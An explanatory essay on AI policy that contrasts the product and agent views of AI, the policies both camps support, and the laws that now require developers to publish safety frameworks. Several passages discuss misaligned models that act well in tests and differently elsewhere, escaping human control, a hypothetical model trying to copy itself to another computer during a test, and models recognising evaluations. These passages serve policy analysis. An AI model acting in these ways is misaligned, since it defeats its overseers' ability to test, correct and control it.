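# AI policies supported both by those who see AI as a product and by those who see it as an autonomous agent

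## Two views of AI and the rules each one suggests

Government advisers disagree about what kind of thing artificial intelligence (AI) is. On the *product view*, AI is a tool that companies make and people use, so governments can handle it much as they handle other powerful technologies, with product safety rules, liability for harm, the existing law of each sector and investment in society's ability to absorb shocks. On the *agent view*, advanced AI may come to act on its own goals and escape human control, so governments may have to limit its development and release directly. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argued that the most urgent disputes over AI policy come down to this disagreement.

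Two groups of writers have come to stand for the two views. Both published their main statement in April 2025.

### The product view

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published the first, *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, not that its effects will be minor. They expect it to change society as those did, over decades and under the direction of people and institutions.

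They argue that change will be slow by separating three stages that most talk of "AI progress" runs together. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn the method into products. Then people and organisations have to adopt the products, and often reorganise themselves before they gain much. Each stage has its own speed limit. Electric motors made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which improved its test results but couldn't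 help doctors detect cases they didn't already suspect.

If this is right, rapid progress in the laboratory is not dangerous in itself. In September 2025, the pair wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and harms both arrive when somebody deploys a system. People can step in at many points during deployment.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which people could lose control of AI. Rising capability may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may then act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on *alignment*, which means training systems to pursue what their makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power, mostly through familiar engineering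 methods: audits, live monitoring, fail-safes, actions that a person can reverse, and access limited to what a task requires. They expect companies to use such controls because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, with regulation applying where that incentive falls short.

Those who see AI as a product worry most about risks from people and organisations using it for their own ends. For example, a fraudster might ask a model for a persuasive email. The model lacks the context to distinguish marketing from theft, so training it to refuse does little good, and the useful defences are downstream, in mail filters, browsers and staff training. They also worry about inequality, surveillance, job losses and concentrated power. They call catastrophe from a misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is.

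### The agent view

The second statement was *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Later in 2025, the group replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

AI companies use the word "agent" in a more ordinary sense, for software that carries out tasks with many steps. Asked to fix a bug, for example, an agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used the term for general-purpose systems that can act autonomously, plan ahead and pursue goals. Scholars and marketers seldom say how much autonomy they mean, which *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) identifies as a source of confusion. Both sides accept that agents in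 the everyday sense exist, and Narayanan leads a team at Princeton that evaluates them. The two sides disagree about whether more capable systems will pursue aims that nobody gave them, and persist when people try to stop them.

The argument that they might starts with AI companies using models to help write code and run experiments. This speeds up the research that produces better models, which then help more, in a loop called *recursive self-improvement*. In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected this loop to begin within two to ten years and to end with systems that would make most present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. The group expects progress to speed up continuously until it is extremely fast, without a sudden jump.

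In this view, slow diffusion offers little protection because the adopters who matter first are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces. A hospital's caution can delay a sepsis tool for years, but it doesn't affect a laboratory that uses its own models to design the next ones. The group also thinks that the least careful users set the pace, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their institutions having set a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, note that although 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, this came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The figures don't really conflict, since one side counted users and the other counted hours, and neither measures how fast AI research itself can go.

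*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a short version of the usual explanation of how an AI system could end up with goals its makers did not choose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI. A modern model's behaviour depends on hundreds of billions of numbers set by an automated training process, not on code that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read a goal off those numbers or adjust them by hand to install a different one. Developers see only how the model behaves, and it can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

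The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and monitoring will work on systems near human level, and values them as a way to gain time. Its members expect these controls to fail beyond that level, and they compare a superintelligent system with the wrong goals to a disloyal intelligence officer. An ordinary security engineer can assume that the spam filter isn't plotting against its owner, but an intelligence service can't assume the same of its staff, however good its passwords, so it puts great effort into making sure its officers are loyal. For the same reason, the group considers alignment indispensable.

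Much therefore depends on recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor long wrote little about it because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology, in the time it takes to gather real-world experience and change organisations, which a cleverer design would not shorten. More recently, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that people should take it seriously and that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity occurs. He still denies that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

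### What each side wants from the law

Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly regulate how AI is used, not how it is developed, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. That gives a large role to regulators who already know their sector. Narayanan and Kapoor's model case is self-driving cars, where Cruise deployed aggressively, had its licence revoked and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They credit both the market and the regulators for this outcome. They also see a place for liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, but note that courts may struggle to establish what caused an injury and that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

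Their main recommendation is *resilience*, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its source. This includes a free press, fair labour markets, stronger cyber defences and tighter screening of the materials for biological weapons. It also includes wide access to AI, so that defenders have good tools and a handful of companies don't hold all the power. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it at the centre of policy, alongside serious reform of existing institutions.

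People who hold the agent view look first to *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. A government could require a licence to train or distribute the most capable models, restrict exports of the chips that training needs, or forbid certain releases. Scher and colleagues have drafted one of the strictest versions, an international agreement led by the United States and China. Its central limit is on the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

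- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, they could train freely.

To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check how their owners use them. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. The result would be a halt, possibly for decades, though people could keep using today's safe applications. Some people with the agent view propose less. *AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a slowdown by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In August the project followed it with tentative proposals for regulation within the United States.

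Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation would fail and cause harm. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Scher and colleagues, on the other side, give some support to the second point. They acknowledge that better algorithms and data make a model of any given size more capable each year, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time. This is one reason they want to restrict research as well as chips. They list lost benefits and the end of the American lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan. They also say it could lead to authoritarian rule in some ways, though they think the present course carries more of that risk, and they admit that the political will for an agreement does not exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction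 unacceptable.

The underlying disagreement is about how to act on a risk that nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of AI catastrophe are personal judgments with no sound method behind them, and that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war forecasts are shaky too, and that in early 2020 many commentators dismissed the coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. Its members say that being very unsure of a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. That seems right, but it leaves open whether an uncertain danger can justify restrictions as heavy as licences and halts.

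### Open-weight models

Some measures are harder to agree on because people who hold the two views expect them to have opposite effects. The clearest case is the *open-weight model*. Its developer publishes the trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone can run the model and nobody can undo the release.

Suppose a company releases such a model and it is very good at finding security flaws in software. On the product view, the release mostly helps defenders. Hospitals and small firms can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker gets in, and outside researchers can study the model's risks. Software makers can choose among many models, so a flaw in one does not expose every application at once, as flaws in Microsoft Windows exposed much of the world's software to worms in the 2000s. Criminals can use the model too, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect motivated attackers to build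 their own tools anyway, and they judge that automated bug-finding tends to favour the defender.

On the agent view, the same release could be dangerous and irreversible. If the model, or a stronger one built from it, pursues its own goals, no company can switch off every copy, and governments have to monitor thousands of users instead of a handful of developers. Giving the model to more defenders does not help either, because, as the AI Futures Project points out, there is no defence if the attacker's AI and the defender's AI are both misaligned.

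Narayanan and Kapoor write that their own proposal, fostering open models, would help to govern a normal technology but would "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence". Restricting powerful AI to a few firms might contain a superintelligence while giving those firms more market power. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote open models for now and be ready to change course.

The AI Futures Project objects to part of this picture. Its members do not want to ban open models while leaving corporate AI alone, and they doubt that more than a tiny minority of safety groups do. They expect the large companies to reach dangerous capabilities well before any open project, and would regulate the companies first. So the example shows a real conflict between two kinds of defence, but it poorly represents what most people with the agent view want today. The conflict would remain even if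 nobody proposed a ban, because a limit on training compute can block open models without mentioning open weights. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B. Both are open-weight models above the 10^24 limit, so the limit would forbid training similar models.

### Mixed views and shared policies

Few people fit either description exactly. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and found two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The clusters overlap a good deal. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in five agreed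 with both statements. These percentages are rough, because the sample was small and only about a tenth of those invited replied. Mixed views are still plausible, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that a person can consistently accept their account of the economy and reject their account of safety, although they warn that blending the two worldviews more freely tends to produce contradictions.

The two author groups fall within a wider range of views. People who want all AI research to stop go much further than the AI Futures Project, and people who think AI is mostly hype are much more dismissive of it than Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to being called sceptics.

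The two groups also agree on a good deal of policy. The AI Futures Project described its opponents as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", and both groups set out their common ground in November 2025, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Five measures have backing under both views:

- Transparency rules require developers to publish how they assess and limit the severe risks of their models.
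- Incident reporting requires them to tell the authorities when an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees who report dangers from dismissal and other retaliation.
- Government evaluation capacity means public bodies with the staff, equipment and access to test models for themselves.
- Better measurement tracks what AI can do outside the laboratory, how people use it and how far it is speeding up AI research.

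## Why people who disagree about AI can back the same policy

### The joint essay

The joint essay by the two author groups grew out of a July 2025 workshop on how far AI companies might automate their own research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, reported that participants with strong opinions formed two clusters, which easily talked past each other. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much sooner.

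Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. Over two days they looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Carlini later drafted a statement of what the groups had in common. He revised it with Larsen, Kapoor, Narayanan, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it on 12 November 2025.

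The groups' forecasts for the next few years overlap. The AI Futures Project also accepts that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds *strong AGI* (artificial general intelligence), meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and cheaper. The groups could therefore discuss policy for the years before strong AGI without agreeing on when it will arrive.

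Their recommendations include the five shared policies and go further:

- Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should explain in detail why they believe their systems are safe to use.
- Independent auditors should evaluate systems during training and at the end of it.
- Independent researchers need a legal safe harbour so that they can study the safety of models.
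- Governments should help to coordinate defences that AI companies can't put in place themselves.
- Nobody should give today's AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Alignment research is worth paying for, but people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, because it brings benefits and teaches people about the risks.
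- Governments should look out for very rapid capability gains that a company keeps secret.

On several points the groups give the same advice for different reasons, and those reasons would lead them to different advice later. For example, both oppose giving AI control of critical systems now. But the members of the AI Futures Project think it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI once somebody has rigorously shown that it is aligned or under adequate control, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to remain a large part of what people do. The side that is more afraid of AI is therefore also more open to putting it in charge some day, presumably because it expects AI to become much more capable.

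The two sides also disagree about how far a company could get by secretly automating its research. Both object to the secrecy because it would keep outsiders from overseeing the work or coordinating a response. Narayanan and Kapoor also want the information because recursive self-improvement would count against their framework.

### Policies that help on either view

Narayanan and Kapoor had already sorted policies by how much each depends on their being right. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divided measures for resilience into four categories:

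- *Broad social resilience* covers protection for the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- *Prerequisites for defence and policymaking* include research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
- *Measures that help whatever happens to AI* include early warning systems, defences against known risks, legal protection for researchers, reporting of adverse events and whistleblower protection.
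- *Measures that help if AI is normal technology* include open-weight releases and other ways to promote competition, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators in place of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call everything in the first three categories "no regret". They recommend the measures in the last category only with caution, because those measures might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Four of the five shared policies are among the no-regret measures. The fifth, better measurement, comes under a separate goal of reducing uncertainty about AI. They want governments to weigh every AI policy partly by the evidence it would produce.

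This sorting is based on *robustness*. A robust policy stays helpful, or at least does no harm, if the main assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Even a single person can apply this test, since someone who leans heavily towards the product view but can't rule out the agent view can check a policy against both.

People used the phrase "no regrets" in climate policy well before they applied it to AI. In the 1990s, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used it for measures whose benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air, at least equal their cost to society, even without counting the benefit to the climate. Home insulation is a typical example, because it lowers heating bills even for a homeowner who doubts that the planet is warming.

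Applying that demanding test to AI would mean asking whether incident reporting pays for itself through benefits such as fewer faulty products, without counting the danger of AI escaping control. People who call AI policies "no-regrets" usually apply a weaker test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025 for about 80 people from government, industry and research. It reports strong agreement on "no-regrets" actions, defined as steps that improve preparedness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions. The policy options that followed include government capacity to test models and a trusted channel for reporting incidents. But a measure can meet that definition and still waste money if the danger never comes. The forum's partner and funder,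 the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the participants may also have been more willing than most to pay for preparation.

People who see AI as a product may still object to a policy labelled "low-regret". *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) offers the US government 23 "low-regret" recommendations and was published by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. One of its tests is that a measure should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. The list includes transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but also tighter export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. Narayanan and Kapoor class export controls as nonproliferation, which they expect to do harm. Fist and colleagues checked their list against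 a future in which automated research stalls, which is different from checking it against the whole product view.

Calling a policy robust therefore assumes that one has considered all the futures that matter and knows whether the policy does good or harm in each. The second assumption is harder to meet than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it is uncertain whether AI policies will help or harm, as well as by how much. They use this point against elaborate cost-benefit calculations, but it also applies to their own list of no-regret policies. A robust policy may also be too weak, since a rule that does a little good in every future can still leave people badly exposed in the worst one.

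### Agreement without shared reasons

A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both support a speed limit for quite different reasons. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how people in a legal dispute reach this kind of agreement. They try to agree on the result and on a fairly modest explanation for it, and leave fundamental principles alone. If an abstraction divides them, they move to something more specific. Sunstein saw this as a source of social stability and a way for people who differ deeply to show each other respect.

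Scholars of AI policy have since applied the idea to their own field, where people worried about present harms such as biased algorithms have often disagreed with people worried about much more advanced systems. It suits cases where people must act before they can resolve their disagreement.

Such an agreement differs from robustness because it doesn't require anyone to hedge. One legislator may be certain that AI will always be a tool, and another that it will try to escape control. Neither has any use for a policy that works in both futures, since each believes in only one. They can still vote for the same incident-reporting law. The first wants the kind of record that aviation regulators keep of aircraft faults, and the second wants early evidence of systems that resist their operators.

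Legislators' different reasons for supporting a bill matter again when they write its details, so agreeing on its definitions is much more important than agreeing on its title. Suppose a model tries to copy itself to another computer during a test, but fails and hurts nobody. A legislator who sees AI as an autonomous agent would consider that the most important report of the year, while one who sees it as a product might not consider it an incident at all.

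Sunstein (2007) later drew a related distinction in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, between agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, and agreements on particular doctrines and practices. The first kind makes it possible to write a constitution, and the second to live under one. But as the Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) notes, an agreement on an abstraction can hide large disagreements about particular cases.

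The joint essay falls somewhere between these two kinds. "Give whistleblowers more protection" is more definite than "make AI safe", but the essay doesn't specify which employees the law should cover, which authority should receive the reports or what the penalty for retaliation should be. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed over details like these. Toner and colleagues found that they generally wanted more transparency, but differed on whether it should be compulsory and on what companies should tell the public and what they should tell only the government. "Transparency" could therefore mean publishing whatever a company chooses or filing confidential reports under threat of a fine.

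Attempts to include still more parties tend to become more abstract. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough stability among rival powers for anyone to build that coexistence. Yuan (2026), in a summary of the same title for a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights the paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that would rule out their self-determination. Few governments would disagree. But people who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up could both accept all of this, so it gives legislators little to put in a bill. Its more modest use is to give people who distrust each other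 a place to start talking.

Incompletely theorized agreements also handle change poorly, because parties who never discussed their reasons may not know what would end the agreement. The AI Futures Project has stated a condition under which it might change its mind about the rule on critical systems, but for most of the shared policies nobody has stated such a condition. Agreeing early can also end an argument that, with more time, might have led both sides to a better policy.

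### Keeping options open

The third justification depends on what a policy lets a government do later. In their essay *Radical Optionality* (20 April 2026), Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This ability can be valuable even if governments never use it, just as a fire brigade is valuable in a year without fires.

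Their argument rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that somebody will develop AI within ten years that transforms society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring or how best to manage them.
- A technology with such large military as well as civilian uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
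- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The last of these matters most in practice. A government can write an emergency order in a day, but hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting lawful, flexible powers takes longer. Winter and Bullock would therefore start with transparency and reporting rules, whistleblower protection, evaluations of models, better hiring and security against the theft of models. These cover most of the five shared policies. The "radical" part is their view that, given what is at stake, governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation. They say even a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure would not be a good reason to refuse.

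Someone who holds the product view might reject the ten-year assumption, and without it the case for nearly unlimited spending would fail. Narayanan and Kapoor still support many of the same measures on grounds of robustness, but that argument justifies a sensible budget, not an open-ended one. So two people who support a testing agency for different reasons may still disagree by a factor of ten about how many people it should employ.

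The same reasoning counts against deregulation that closes off options. In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because it would have removed state rules before federal rules existed to replace them, and Congress seldom reverses a law.

Option value can fail in at least three ways. The option may expire, for example if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model before the government is ready to act. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation alone may stop being enough. The information a government is waiting for may also never arrive, or may not settle anything. And the government may use its new powers badly. Winter and Bullock discuss this last objection as the worry that regulators with new powers will imagine problems to use them on. In response, they propose oversight by elected officials and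 measures that are hard to abuse. For the same reason, they leave broader emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite the US government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, where in their view officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies against a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

Policies meant to keep options open can also differ in which options they keep. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND paper, want to maximise the long-term choices of American leaders whatever course AGI takes, but they say that theirs is not a strategy for restricting the pace of progress. IFP wants the government to be able to restrict that pace if automated research becomes dangerous. It proposes setting thresholds in advance and moving computing power and staff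 to safer work if a company crosses one. Fist and colleagues think that opposing camps might accept such a rule because they disagree about whether anyone will ever reach the threshold. Someone who is sure that no company will reach it gives up very little by agreeing to the rule.

### A worked example

To see how these arguments differ, suppose a government is considering three policies: a disclosure rule for AI developers, a licence for training powerful models, and public support for open-weight releases. The scores below compare each policy with doing nothing. "Dangerous" means that advanced AI may escape human control. The scores are invented, and only their pattern matters.

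| Policy | If AI is normal | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | +2 | +3 |
| Licensing | −4 | +10 |
| Support for open release | +4 | −10 |

Disclosure has a positive score in both columns, so it is better than doing nothing whichever view is right. People can see this without estimating a probability, which is a considerable advantage because Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates. They explain in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar past events, such as the accident records that car insurers use, or a precise model, such as one based on the rules of poker. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

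People who are willing to use probabilities can go further. Let *p* be the probability that AI is dangerous. The expected score of each policy is its score in each column, weighted by how likely that column is:

- Disclosure: 2(1 − *p*) + 3*p* = 2 + *p*
- Licensing: −4(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = −4 + 14*p*
- Open release: 4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*

Disclosure has a positive expected value at every *p*, but it is the best single policy only when *p* is between about 0.13 and 0.46. Open release does better below that range, and licensing does better above it. Someone who puts *p* at 0.02 expects 3.72 from open release and 2.02 from disclosure. Someone who puts it at 0.98 expects 9.72 from licensing and 2.98 from disclosure. Neither would rank disclosure first, but both would support adding it to another policy if the government could do so without weakening either policy.

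People who call a policy "no regret" are comparing it only with doing nothing. Decision theorists measure regret as the gap between the result of a choice and the best available result. By that standard, a government that chose disclosure alone would have 2 points of regret if AI proved normal and 7 if it proved dangerous.

Calculating option value requires the probabilities. Suppose the government must choose between licensing and open release, but a perfect test could first reveal whether AI is dangerous. With the test, it would choose open release in a normal world and licensing in a dangerous one, for an expected score of 4 + 6*p*, or 5.8 at *p* = 0.3. Without the test, the better choice is licensing, with an expected score of only 0.2. The test therefore adds 5.6 to the expected score, far more than either policy scores without it.

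The same test is worth very little to someone who is almost certain, because it would nearly always confirm the choice they were already going to make. Its value is 0.40 at *p* = 0.02 and 0.16 at *p* = 0.98. A convinced member of either camp can therefore welcome more evidence but do little to get it, without being inconsistent.

Real evidence is also less reliable than a perfect test. If the test gives the right answer 75% of the time in either kind of world, its value at *p* = 0.3 falls from 5.6 to 2.7. At *p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.98 its value is zero, because neither result would shift a nearly certain person's belief enough to change the decision.

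Toner and colleagues describe how each side at the CSET workshop could explain away evidence for the other. When a model struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited general intelligence, and people who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. The workshop concluded that new data on automated research may not settle the dispute in advance, although the participants still wanted the data.

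The case for gathering evidence is therefore strongest for people in the middle. That may include a legislature as a whole, even if its most vocal members are at the two ends. People with settled views can support it for other reasons, such as hoping to persuade the undecided or to catch a company breaking its promises.

### What the shared policies cost

All of the shared policies have downsides, and large enough downsides would undo the argument for them. In the example, adding more than 2 points of downside would make disclosure do more harm than good if AI is normal. People with the product view would then have no reason to support it except as a hedge.

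Compliance probably costs the large companies little. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, which never took effect, would have required about five companies to send the government one email each every few months. The estimate is rough, comes from two supporters of such rules, and leaves out the work that goes into the email. Winter and Bullock expect taxpayers to bear the larger share of their programme's cost. IFP wants Congress to give the federal body that tests AI models at least $84 million a year. The independent audits that the joint essay also recommends would cost companies more than reporting.

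The harm from revealing secrets is harder to judge. If companies publish how their systems work, competitors and foreign governments can read it. Winter and Bullock would have companies give sensitive details to a government office in confidence and publish only the rest. They concede that an overly broad whistleblower law could help employees take trade secrets with them, and that companies would have to defend themselves against some frivolous lawsuits. IFP generally prefers public disclosure and thinks the commercial risks are manageable, but it would not force companies to publish the technical details of automated research. Even supporters of transparency have not settled how much disclosure is worth the risk.

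A disclosure law may also reduce the information that a government receives. Some workshop participants with government experience told Toner and colleagues that AI companies were quite willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could make companies more careful, because their lawyers would have more say over what they share. It could also set a fixed list of required facts that soon goes out of date. The effect might be small, but if it were large, a transparency rule would leave officials knowing less whichever view of AI is right, and so would fail the test of robustness.

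The biggest drawback of a shared policy may be the political attention it takes up. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, as Winter and Bullock note, so a disclosure bill may take the place of something else. That hardly matters to a person who wants little regulation, but it matters a great deal to someone who puts *p* at 0.98 and would exchange an expected 9.72 for 2.98. For this reason, some people with the agent view worry that modest agreements mainly use up time.

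Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier development, or a moratorium on new data centres, has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should back the smaller measures and keep campaigning. The example shows when that reply holds. Suppose disclosure is certain to pass and there is time for only one bill. The person at 0.98 should still choose disclosure unless licensing has a better than 31% chance of passing, because 31% of 9.72 is about what disclosure offers with certainty. Two people could therefore agree completely about the danger of AI and still disagree about whether to support the shared policies first, because one of them is more hopeful about Congress.

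## Publishing safety plans and having them audited

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish a *safety framework*, a developer's own account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union asks for something similar in a voluntary code that accompanies its AI Act.

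The American laws follow an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The report came from a group of academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice after he vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm, and that the companies hold much of the expertise needed to choose well. The state therefore trusts companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence about those precautions, and relies on public bodies to check that evidence. So far the states have developed the trust part of this approach much further than the verification part.

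### From plan to published report

A developer first writes the framework, listing the dangers it will look for, such as help with making a biological weapon. The developer usually sets a threshold for each danger, which is a level of capability at which it promises stronger precautions. It also describes those precautions and says who decides whether they are good enough.

Next, the developer tests each new model against the thresholds. Testers may ask the model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, or let it attack a practice computer network. Tests cannot prove that a model would never do something dangerous, so the company has to argue from several kinds of evidence. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Later claims are that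 the misalignment Anthropic knows about will do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong. Models may, for instance, recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

At or before release, the developer publishes a transparency report on the model. Under the state laws, a large developer has to summarise its risk assessments and their results and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* that the company must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can later see what it removed. The published report lets anybody compare what the company promised with what it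 did. A rival's engineer may notice a missing test, or a journalist may ask why a threshold has moved.

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), all three states require developers to give officials confidential assessments of catastrophic risk and confidential reports of serious incidents. In California, for instance, large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

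A company can be franker in a confidential report than in a public one, but customers, scientists and voters can't act on a report they never see. A confidential report also does little good if the officials who receive it can't judge it. The Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University warns that regulation may not go beyond transparency unless the people who receive disclosures also become able to vet them.

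### How the laws compare

The table sets out the main publication duties in the three state laws and in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
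| What they publish | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What officials receive in confidence | Risk assessments | Risk assessments | Risk assessments | Full framework and full report on each model |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly audit | External evaluation, with exceptions |
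| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Attorney general; no private lawsuits | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws are similar partly by design. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to the privacy association IAPP, New York and California differed markedly on definitions, duties and penalties until the amendment, signed in March 2026, aligned New York's law with California's. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated on purpose. DLA Piper sees a national standard emerging without action by Congress.

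Smaller developers have lighter duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that in New York any developer of a model above the computing threshold must publish a transparency report, but only the large ones must publish a framework. A laboratory with investors but no sales therefore escapes the main duties, however capable its models are. The state threshold is also about 25 times the estimated training computation of DeepSeek-R1, so a developer can release a strong open-weight model without having to publish a report. People with the product view may like these exemptions because they protect competition and small firms. They are more worrying on the agent view, because a model can be dangerous without being profitable or expensive to train.

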